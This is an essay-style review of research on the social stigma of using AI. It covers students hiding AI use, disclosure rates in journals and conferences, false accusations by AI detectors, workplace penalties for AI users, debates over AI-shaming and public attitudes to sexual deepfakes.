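AI use spread among students within about two years. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, with usable answers from 634 of about 2,760 students. Contractor and Reyes estimate that 82.7% of students used AI during the semester and 37% used it at least a few times a week. They cite similar figures of 87.5% for Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 85% for coursework use among American college students in 2025.

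Much of this use is similar to asking a tutor. Among Middlebury students who use AI, 85.1% said they had used it to explain concepts, and only 25.2% said they had used it to write essays. Contractor and Reyes point out that the low figure for essays could mean that students are reluctant to have AI write for them or reluctant to admit that they do.

Students' guesses about their peers help to show whether they avoid AI or hide their use of it. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 survey at Dartmouth College in which 66.4% of students said they often used AI to explain difficult concepts, and students guessed that 72.3% of their peers did. Only 17.0% admitted using it to draft essays, but students guessed that 63.4% of their peers did. The gap was much larger for this contested use than for the respectable one. If the guesses were right, almost three in four of the students who drafted essays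 with AI were denying it. If the admissions were right, students greatly overestimated how many of their classmates did it.

Such an overestimate can weaken the norm by itself. In the same Dartmouth survey, 39.9% felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many of their peers did.

Contractor and Reyes cite two other studies that support the lower figures. One used a survey method that reduces the pressure to give respectable answers, and estimated that 16% of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so, while 69% had used it for university tasks. In the other, the share of high school students who reported cheating hardly changed after the release of ChatGPT. Neither study included the Dartmouth question, and the dispute over the athletes in Daegu showed that two protective survey methods can produce very different estimates. Still, students probably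 conceal some of their use of AI to draft essays and exaggerate how common it is.

### Who obeys a ban

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how likely they were to use AI under different class policies. If a class allowed AI freely, 52.5% said they were likely to use it, compared with 13.3% if the class banned it. But each student rated all the policies in one question, which made it obvious that the answers ought to differ.

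Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, avoided this problem. Between November 2023 and April 2024, they asked 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school to imagine taking an eight-week course on environmental policy. Some students, chosen at random, read that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework, and the rest read that the professor forbade it. Each student then said how likely they would be to use it throughout the course.

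Among men, 87.3% intended to use ChatGPT if the professor allowed it and 66.7% if the professor forbade it. Among women, the share fell from 82.8% to 45.6%. In a class of 55 men and 45 women, about the proportions of the sample, a ban would reduce the number of students intending to use ChatGPT from 85 to 57, and men's share of this group would rise from 56% to 64%.

Women with the highest admission grades responded most strongly to the ban, while men responded about equally at every grade level. This pattern is less certain than the overall difference between men and women, because only 328 students gave a valid admission grade and each grade group included few women. Women were also more inclined to think that AI use was cheating. Half of them disagreed that using ChatGPT to help with assignments was cheating, compared with 64% of men.

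These results suggest that a ban mainly restrains students who care about rules or about their professor's opinion. But sex and grades are only rough proxies for conscientiousness, and the students reported what they intended to do, not what they did. Carvajal and colleagues doubt that women were simply giving more respectable answers, because this would not easily explain why the response varied with grades. However, the students who care most about a professor's opinion may be both the most likely to obey and the least willing to say that they would disobey, even in an anonymous survey.

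Students who obey AI bans may also be at a disadvantage. In a second experiment, Carvajal and colleagues asked Norwegian managers to rate invented job candidates, and the managers rated women with top grades 7.6% higher if they had AI skills. Some Middlebury students called blanket bans unfair because those who follow the rule compete with classmates who use AI secretly.

### Students who feel ashamed and carry on

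Other students feel bad about using AI and do it anyway. *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam et al., 2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students at four American universities, conducted between July and November 2025. Trained undergraduates did the interviews, since students might be guarded with a professor, and did not ask directly about shame or guilt.

The researchers relied on a distinction psychologists often make between guilt, which concerns an act and tends to make people want to put it right, and shame, which concerns the whole self and tends to make people withdraw or hide. Most of what the students described was closer to shame. They closed tabs, switched windows when a professor walked past and turned down the brightness of their screens. One honors student did not want her teacher to think she was one of "those students". Another felt like a fraud as a programmer.

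Some students enforced the norm as well as suffering from it. One said she quietly judged classmates she saw using ChatGPT, so she would not use it in front of strangers. Like the athletes who condemned doping and also tested positive, she helped maintain a norm she was breaking. In another class, students shamed a teacher who had used AI to come up with ideas.

Several students described a cycle in which they used AI, felt ashamed, resolved to stop and went back to it at the next deadline. Shame could also increase AI use. One student hesitated to go to her professor's office hours because he would know that she was struggling, so she asked AI for help instead. Some students felt like cheaters even in courses where the instructor allowed AI, which suggests that permission does not quickly remove the stigma.

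Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame and guilt affected how openly people used AI more than the use itself. However, everyone they interviewed used AI at least every couple of weeks, so the sample excluded any student whom shame had deterred altogether. The interviews therefore show that some people use AI despite feeling ashamed, but not how often shame stops people from using it.

Some graduate students also hide their AI use. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a large American university in 2025. All but one used AI, 17 described a stigma attached to it, and 15 chose carefully whom to tell. One compared being known as a ChatGPT user to wearing a scarlet letter, because people might think the ideas weren't really the student's own. Another told friends in a bar about using AI to translate, but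 kept quiet in the laboratory about using it for research code.

Many of the graduate students had cut back on AI for some tasks, mostly for practical reasons. Twenty-two had dropped it where checking its output took more effort than it saved. One stopped using it to find research papers after it kept inventing them, and another relied on it less after forgetting basic steps in statistical programming. Stigma seems to have affected mainly what they told other people. Sixteen also mentioned that their institution had no AI policy, and Viana and colleagues argue that this encouraged secrecy. Without a rule, students could not tell what would happen if they admitted using AI, so it seemed safest not to mention it.

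### Journals that ask for disclosure

In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told authors to declare AI use, and large publishers adopted similar policies. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals that rank in the top quarter of their fields and found that about 70% had a policy on AI in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 journals did not mention AI.

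He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their main method uses statistical patterns in word use across many papers, so it cannot identify individual users. AI writing rose steeply from 2023, and just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

This is weak evidence that disapproval cannot restrain researchers, because hardly any of the journals disapproved. Almost all the journals with a policy let authors use AI for writing if they declared it. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers. A better test would compare the 27 journals that banned AI with similar ones that didn't, but there are too few of them to reveal much.

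He and Bu searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

But they searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, and many journals tell authors to put the statement elsewhere, often just before the references, so the true number of disclosures must be higher. Even if the search missed nine out of ten disclosures, the total would be 760 papers, or 1%, and papers with signs of AI would still have outnumbered disclosures by about four to one in early 2025.

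Shame is only one possible reason that authors don't disclose AI use. The method cannot distinguish a paper that a chatbot wrote from one that it polished, and most researchers see little wrong with polishing. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than 90% of 5,229 academics accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions. Many authors may think such help is no more worth mentioning than a spelling checker. They would then be neglecting the disclosure rule because the practice seems normal to them, which a researcher counting disclosures could easily mistake for concealment.

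Economists show a similar split between using AI for prose and using it for other work. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) studied economics working papers, which circulate before journal publication. The share disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify mentioned tasks such as coding, data work or analysis, and most of the rest mentioned only writing. Only about one in eight papers whose prose a detector flagged as AI-like disclosed AI use. Economists may consider AI-written code more acceptable than AI-written prose, or they may think readers need to know about the code because its errors could change the results.

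### Conferences that put the question to authors

Disclosure is far more common in computer science, where the main conferences have made it easier and more expected. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference.

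ICLR had told authors to disclose AI use and encouraged them to do so in a separate section. EMNLP let authors disclose it in the paper or in a submission checklist. Both conferences prompted authors to think about the question, much as the list of possible authors in the postcard experiment prompted people to credit the AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi also read the checklists and searched whole papers, while He and Bu searched two sections. Computer scientists may be more relaxed about AI because many of them build it, and the conference papers were more recent than most of the journal papers. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the form itself.

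ICLR has since made the section on AI use compulsory. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027. None claimed that the authors had worked without AI. Of the 160, 159 reported some kind of help from AI, and the other mentioned AI only as part of the method it studied. AI use had spread in the intervening year, but some of the 36% of authors who had said nothing a year earlier had probably used it too.

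| Papers | How authors could disclose | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Policies varied, and the search covered two sections | 0.43% |
| Economics working papers, July–October 2026 (Fourie) | Mostly voluntary | About 20% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | In the paper or a checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section encouraged | 64% |
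| ICLR 2027, sample of 160 (Leysen and colleagues) | Separate section compulsory | 99% |

A disclosure of AI use can reveal very little. Among the ICLR 2026 statements, 96.5% mentioned using AI to edit the paper, which computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi rated as one of the uses least in need of disclosure. Only 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data, which the same respondents rated as the use most in need of it. Nearly half of the statements listed things AI had not done.

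Ninety-five papers with no authors in common contained the same statement, word for word, that AI had helped only with language and that the authors took full responsibility for the content. A leading AI detector flagged the statement itself as AI-generated. Some of the 95 teams may well have used AI exactly as described, but readers cannot tell which. If authors paste in a standard paragraph to satisfy the conference, a high disclosure rate shows that they will admit to using AI to polish their writing, but it is little evidence that they admit to more embarrassing uses.

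The compulsory section seems to have led authors to admit a wider range of uses. In Leysen and colleagues' sample, 61 papers reported help with the text and similar tasks, 37 added help with code, another 37 reported help with the research, such as ideas or analysis, and 24 described an AI that had done research work largely on its own. At ICLR 2026, only 16.1% of the statements had mentioned code. AI agents also became much better at research during that year, so the change can't be used to measure how much more candid authors became.

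### Does an honest statement cost authors anything?

Authors have less reason to hide AI use if nobody marks them down for it. Conferences now also use AI in reviewing, so Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers respond to disclosures. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced each paper's statement on AI use with versions ranging from a claim that the authors had used no AI to an admission that AI had done everything, leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. Six AI reviewers, including models from Anthropic and Google, then rated the papers from 0 to 10.

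Admitting AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings, with average changes ranging from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.13. When told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings, by about 0.1 to 0.5 points. All six gave lower ratings when told that AI had done all the work, in one case by more than 4 points.

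Small penalties can matter at a conference that rejects most papers. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top-rated 27.4% of papers, the same share as ICLR 2026, and changed one accepted paper's statement at a time to disclose the use of an AI agent. Where the penalty was significant, the paper's chance of rejection rose by 8 to 18 percentage points beyond what a second reading by the same reviewer would cause. The risk is greatest for an author who discloses alone, because the ranking would stay the same if every paper lost the same number of points.

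The experiment had no human reviewers, and it used only one wording for each level of AI use, so the reviewers may have been reacting to a particular phrase. According to Leysen and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper, although experiments have found that colleagues and employers penalize people who use AI at work.

In an experiment that Mirończuk describes, 402 members of the American public trusted a researcher less for delegating part of a project to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. The participants did not know whether the researcher had checked the work. An expert reviewer who could read the paper might react differently.

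The philosopher Michele Loi (2026) suggests in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* that the pressure to stay silent grows with the importance of the work. Loi argues that a disclosure is permanent and does its harm early, so an author has most to lose by making one in a career-defining paper. Terms such as "substantial AI assistance" are vague enough for an honest author to choose the flattering reading. Loi presents this as reasoning, not as a finding, but it fits the behavior of the AI reviewers, which punished only the admissions that revealed most about who had done the research.

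Disclosing AI use can also expose researchers to bias unrelated to cheating. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that an author who admits to AI translation reveals that English is probably not their first language, and a reviewer may be biased against them for it. They recommend hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers until the review is over.

### Wrong accusations by AI detectors

People who write in English as a second language can also be suspected of using AI when they haven't. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. They made few mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing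 in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the error rate fell to about 12%, so a student could have avoided a false accusation by using AI.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. In a 2025 comparison by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the best commercial detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than about one human text in 200 while catching most AI text. Fourie notes that error rates in the same research depend on the kind of text and on how strict a threshold the user chooses. A detector with a low average error rate can therefore have a higher rate for particular groups of writers, and a university would need to test it on its own students' essays to find out.

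Even with an accurate AI detector, a larger share of accusations are wrong when fewer students use AI. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 160 of those and 8 human-written essays, so about 5% of the accused students are innocent. If a strong norm against AI has cut the number of AI-written essays to 20, the detector flags 16 of those and about 10 human-written essays, so 38% of the accused are innocent. Colleges where disapproval deters AI use therefore have more reason to doubt a detector's accusations.

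Fear of a wrong accusation can change how honest people write. Mirończuk cites Hu's warning about a "style tax", in which researchers simplify their grammar and flatten their prose to avoid sounding like a machine. Anyone who estimates AI use by counting telltale words would then mistake this caution for a fall in AI writing.

Hu would rather judge authors by records of how they worked than by a score for the finished text. Mohapatra and Pruthi similarly argue that disclosing AI use before anyone raises a suspicion can serve as evidence if a detector later overestimates how much AI an author used. A student who drafts by hand or in a program that saves every version has much more to show a suspicious teacher than one who writes an essay in a single night or who told nobody about using AI to fix the grammar.

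## Are people punished for using AI at work, and does the penalty last?

In most experiments on the subject, people think less of a worker who uses AI, even when the work is identical. An office worker might have expected less trouble over AI than a student or a novelist, since employers usually care more about whether a job gets done than about who did each part of it. AI use at work is still common. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily.

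### How people judge workers who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. These judgments also affected how people assessed job candidates. The disapproval was real, though workers may still misjudge how strong it is. If workers had only imagined it, the problem might have been pluralistic ignorance, which employers could have solved by telling them what their colleagues really thought.

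In thirteen experiments on work ranging from analytics to creative writing, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who did not, even when the AI had only proofread the text. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) summarize these results in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* and add that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann argue that people may even trust an AI agent working alone more than a human who admits to AI help with the same task, because it is unclear which parts the human was responsible for.

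Patients can react in a similar way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who used it. However, the promise never to use AI may itself have improved people's opinion of the doctors who made it.

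According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, people also give less help to coworkers who work with AI, because they see them as dependent on it and look down on them.

### Paying to punish AI users

Giving a colleague a low rating in an experiment is free, but Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend their own money to punish someone for using AI.

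The researchers first had 143 people in the UK count emojis, such as frogs scattered among pieces of broccoli, in five increasingly difficult grids. Participants earned a fixed fee plus 20 pence for each correct count. Nearly all of them could click a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always right. The researchers recorded how often some of them clicked, while others reported their own clicks and could have lied.

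Next, 491 other people, chosen to represent the UK population, each received 40 pence. They could keep it or spend some of it on destroying the bonuses of people who had counted all five grids correctly. Each penny spent destroyed five pence, so 20 pence wiped out a full £1 bonus. Nobody received the destroyed money.

| Grids counted with AI | Share of bonus destroyed, use recorded | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
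|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every grid. They also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was not a response to AI use.

People who said they had used no AI lost slightly more than people whose records showed that they had used none. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to suspicion, because observers could not rule out a lie. Even so, lying was profitable. Someone who used AI for all five grids would lose about 32 pence by admitting it and about 12 pence by denying it.

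Punishment was also cheap, since destroying 36 pence cost about 7 pence. The median participant destroyed only 20% of a full AI user's bonus, but a minority destroyed much more and raised the average. The task required only effort, so anyone who copied the AI's answers collected the same pay for almost no work. Colleagues have less reason to feel cheated by an employee who uses AI to write a better report.

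### Does the fear of being judged reduce AI use?

To find out whether workers give up AI to protect their image, Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The freelancers sorted images into categories. They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. Everyone earned $10, and 30% would be invited back for double the pay, based on a human resources specialist's opinion.

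For a randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. For another group, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to favor whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

Workers whose AI use was private switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could see their AI use, workers switched in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they turned down good advice. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they became no better at judging when to follow the AI.

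Visibility eliminated about one in seven switches. This was real deterrence, because the software recorded every switch and workers could not hide any. In an ordinary office, where anyone can consult a chatbot on their own phone, some of these workers would probably have kept using AI and concealed it. But Almog expects people to worry more about their image among colleagues they know than in a half-hour job for strangers. The experiment also shows that disapproval can deter a use of AI that harms nobody and improves the work.

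A third group also cut back on AI, even though they were told that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork. Almog found that the workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. After the task, each worker chose whether the public feedback on their profile should emphasize effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback was also going to show whether their AI use was above or below average.

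The workers had good reason to worry. Almog rehired some of them to rate one another and paid raters more if a worker they had rated highly was accurate in the next job. Even so, following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

People also had reasons other than money to use less AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment that paid 220 people only for accuracy in a similar task, which ended with a video call of a minute or two. Half of them knew that the caller would compare their AI use with the average. This half followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate, although being seen to rely on AI risked only a brief awkward moment.

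### How many workers hide their AI use?

The evidence that hiding AI use is widespread is weaker than surveys often suggest. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 knowledge workers as evidence that 53% of employees do not tell their employers about their AI use. In Microsoft's own report, 53% is the share of people using AI at work who worried that using it on important tasks made them look replaceable, and 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. People who were worried or reluctant may still have told their employers, so neither figure measures how many hid their use.

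Many of these figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. An employer who believes that staff secretly use unapproved AI tools has a reason to buy an approved one, and Microsoft sells them. Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI features, ran an experiment in spring 2026 in which 961 American knowledge workers judged the same email. The company concluded that workers who are honest about using AI get labeled as lazy, and recommended that leaders use AI visibly. The finding may well be right, since it agrees with the academic experiments, but the advice would suit Atlassian's business even if the finding were wrong.

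*AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that distinguishes people who simply don't mention using AI from those who actively hide it. Those who hid it wanted to avoid criticism or doubted their own competence.

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and found a motive for hiding it that was closer to pride. Workers could see the ability to remove every trace of AI as proof of professional skill. Making an AI draft match a house style, for example, takes editing skill. Hiding AI use still meant that colleagues learned less from one another about using it.

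Others may just see no reason to mention their AI use. The Microsoft engineers surveyed by Butler et al. were very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing about it, but slightly less keen for them to know.

People also apply a double standard. In research that Sarkar cites, they accepted their own use of AI to write messages but not other people's, and wanted software to disclose other people's use automatically but not their own. In another survey he cites, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not. Because the question mentioned a rival, many of them may have meant that they would switch to it rather than use AI less.

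Shame can also lead people to under-report their AI use. Almog cites a study in which they did so even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Gallup's 53% may therefore be somewhat low. Disapproval has not stopped AI from spreading through offices, though it may have slowed the spread.

### Does the penalty fade as AI becomes normal?

At a large Chinese technology company, the penalty for using AI depended on who was judging. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. Those told that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. Dataconomy (2025) gives the average ratings as 6.18 on an 11-point scale, against 6.80 for an author who had not used AI. Ratings of the code itself hardly differed.

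Researchers often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Here *d* was −0.31, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI user scored below about 62% of the people who worked without AI. Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves imposed a larger penalty (*d* = −0.46), while those who had adopted it imposed almost none (*d* = −0.02).

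If those two figures stay the same, the average penalty depends only on the mix of reviewers. When a share *u* of them use AI, the penalty is:

0.46 × (1 − *u*) + 0.02 × *u*

Butler and colleagues give the company's adoption rate as 41%. At that rate, the formula gives a penalty of 0.28, close to the 0.31 that the researchers measured. The penalty would be 0.15 if 70% of reviewers used AI and 0.03 if 98% did. Disapproval would then fade because the people who disapprove would have become users, which is a simpler reason than in the model where each new user makes the practice less disgraceful.

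Butler and colleagues studied a workplace at the far end of that scale. In the fall of 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece had a label saying either that AI had assisted or that the author had used no AI. The results, published in November 2026, showed that the label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or of the author's competence. The *d* for competence was −0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Reviewers also did not see AI users as lazier or hesitate more to recommend hiring them.

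The same engineers did rate authors with a junior job title as less competent, although the code was the same, so they were evidently willing to mark people down for reasons other than the work. The title shifted their competence ratings about five times as much as the line about AI did.

Butler and colleagues did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the line about AI. At least some had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 optional comments on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 comments on the rest. But a reviewer could easily have read the job title, which stood next to the author's name at the top of the screen, and missed the AI line, which appeared only in the description. Still, going by the study's margin of error, a penalty as large as the one in China could have gone undetected only if more than half of the reviewers missed the line.

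The engineers also all worked for one company, which sells AI coding tools. They had to email their answers to a study coordinator, and several of the researchers were Microsoft employees, so engineers who looked down on AI users had some reason not to say so. The researchers did not preregister their analysis.

Using AI does not always make people more tolerant of others who use it. Almog's freelancers penalized one another for relying on an AI that they had just used for the same job. The penalty for doctors who use AI was stronger among younger participants, although younger people tend to use AI more. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular AI users also punished heavier users more, though their punishment rose less steeply with AI use than other participants' did. Personal experience may matter less than working in a place where everyone can see that AI is accepted, as the Microsoft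 engineers did.

The difference between reviewers in China could also reflect who chose to adopt AI. Engineers who already respected AI users may have been the first to try the tool, and those who despised it may have refused. If so, skeptics whose employer later orders them to use AI might still disapprove of it. The Microsoft result is some evidence against this, because nearly all the engineers there used AI. But people who dislike AI may avoid working at Microsoft.

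The kind of AI use that draws a penalty may also change. The line at Microsoft mentioned only AI assistance, which left a human in charge. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected software fixes more often when they believed that a machine had made them on its own. The AI reviewers of scientific papers likewise objected mainly when AI had done most or all of the research. AI agents now write whole programs, and tools such as Claude Code add a line that names the AI as co-author. Butler and colleagues warn that reviewers may react differently to that line than to the sentence in their study. Colleagues could come to fully accept AI help but still look down on someone who delegates the whole job to it.

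Few workplaces are like Microsoft. Only 16% of American employees use AI daily, so many people who admit to using it will still have a boss or client who rarely uses it.

### Who pays the most?

In the Chinese company, reviewers rated a female engineer 0.83 points lower if she had used AI, about twice the 0.41-point penalty for a male engineer. They also rated women lower overall. If the four groups were about the same size, the published averages work out as follows.

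| Author of the code | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Woman | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Reviewers of the same code rated a man who had used AI about as highly as a woman who had not. Acar and colleagues report that older workers also faced a larger penalty. According to Lean In, which campaigns for women at work, using AI also earns men praise more often than it does women, by a margin of almost 30%.

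Groups that are penalized more for using AI can end up using it less. HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'* says that women and older workers in particular may avoid new technology that could make them look less capable, even when they have access and training. Like the students who obeyed a ban on ChatGPT, the people who respond most to disapproval may give up the largest benefits.

The evidence is mixed on whether these effects differ between groups. The penalty for doctors barely depended on the doctor's characteristics. In Almog's study of freelancers, visibility reduced AI use by similar amounts across demographic groups, but in the companion experiment, minority participants cut back more than white participants did. Butler and colleagues kept the authors' gender ambiguous, so their study cannot show whether the extra penalty for women disappears when everyone uses AI.

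Some workers are penalized just because others suspect them of using AI. Sarkar describes research by Kadoma and colleagues in which people were more likely to suspect men than women, and more likely to suspect freelancers whose profiles suggested an East Asian identity than white Americans. They were also less willing to hire freelancers they suspected. Sarkar also describes a clothing company that publicly accused an artist it had hired of using AI. After a backlash, the company asked him for evidence that he had made the work by hand, then apologized and compensated him.

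### Is it fair to shame people for using AI?

Rachel McNealis, quoted in Tech Policy Press, defines AI shaming as criticism of AI use as "deceitful, lazy, or inherently inferior to human effort". Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks that treating AI-assisted work as shameful, or as not really work, usually serves to protect the boundary around the professional class, whether or not the critics realize it. Lawyers, designers and academics earn money and respect partly because their work takes years of training that most people never get. AI lets people without that training do some of the same work.

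Sarkar compares this with sumptuary laws, which restricted luxuries by rank. Henry VIII of England, for example, banned anyone below the rank of knight from wearing crimson or blue velvet. Sarkar argues that rulers passed such laws when ordinary people could already afford the goods and only a rule could keep the ranks apart. He points out that the critics of AI can write well without it, so they lose nothing by condemning it.

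This explanation is hard to test because people may be unaware of the motive it attributes to them. It also can't be the whole explanation, because a sample of the British public paid to punish people who used AI to count emojis, a task in which nobody has a professional status to defend. Resentment of unearned rewards is enough to explain that result, and it probably explains some of the hostility in offices too. Sarkar's account fits better where the critics belong to a profession that the people they criticize are trying to enter.

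Sarkar concedes that objections to AI can be valid, such as those about the poor quality of much AI-generated material and the damage AI does to people's jobs. He says shaming may be the only way for workers with no influence over technology companies to fight back, but he worries that they direct their anger at other people with little power instead of at those companies.

In *Against AI-shaming*, Lessig (2026) defends people who write with AI, although he does not do so himself. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, Lessig points out that important people constantly rely on staff to write for them, and that everyone has learned to ignore it. He asks why ordinary people should not have the same privilege. If they must feel ashamed of using AI, he writes, "let's shame the relatively powerful for using staff".

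Lessig's comparison is strongest for routine writing. A small landlord who has a chatbot draft a letter to the council is doing what a large property company does with a legal department, and no reader loses anything. The comparison is weaker where the reader relies on the writer's own effort or judgment, as with a literary novel. An employee who receives a personal appraisal will assume that the manager has thought about their work. If a chatbot or an assistant wrote it from two lines of notes, the employee has been misled, and by Lessig's own standard of consistency the manager deserves criticism in either case.

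Undeclared AI work can also make more work for other people, because a colleague who pastes in an unchecked answer leaves the reader to find the errors. Shlomchik (2026) makes a similar complaint about students in *Have You No Shame, Sir?*. He writes that classmates who cheat with AI make discussions hollow and leave others arguing with a chatbot on the course website, and he calls for "a culture of AI shame" at Harvard. He objects to dishonest use, which is no reason to shame a student who uses AI within the rules and discloses it.

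However, nearly all the penalties in these experiments fell on people whose AI use the researchers had disclosed to observers. Some of this may be fair, because good code written with AI is weaker evidence of its author's own skill. But that does not explain why women lost twice as much as men. The penalties also do nothing to discourage deception, which readers have most reason to resent, because people who admit using AI would have to fare clearly better than people who don't. In the emoji experiment, those who admitted using AI for every grid kept only about 3 pence more of each £1 than those whose full use the researchers had recorded, and far less than they could have kept by lying.

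## Does disapproval restrain deepfakes?

Many people who make sexual deepfakes face little disapproval from those around them, because their friends approve or because they tell nobody who would object. Much of the shame falls instead on the person in the picture. Most people do condemn making a sexual deepfake without the person's consent, and they have more reason to disapprove of it than of harmless uses of AI at work, for which workers can still lose standing.

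### Making, sharing and viewing

In April 2025, the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales on behalf of the police. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, report that 92% agreed sexual deepfakes are harmful. But about a quarter found it acceptable, or felt neutral about it, to make, view, share or sell one without the person's consent. Most respondents thought having a phone stolen was worse.

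That quarter combines people who approved with people who were neutral. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a press release from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, separates the two for one scenario, in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells the partner about it and shares it with other people after an argument. Thirteen percent said this should be both legal and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral. The neutral group matters too, because a friend who doesn't object imposes no social penalty.

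People condemn viewing deepfake pornography less than making or sharing it. In 2023, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues asked adults in ten countries which acts should be crimes. Respondents thought viewing deserved punishment less than making or sharing, and that sharing someone's real intimate pictures was worse than sharing fakes (cited in Döring and Le's 2026 overview of research on deepfake pornography). In an American survey of 315 people, respondents largely rejected making and sharing sexually explicit deepfakes, but far fewer strongly opposed seeking them out (MedBound Times, *Respondents Find Seeking Sexually Explicit Deepfakes More Acceptable Than Creating or Sharing*).

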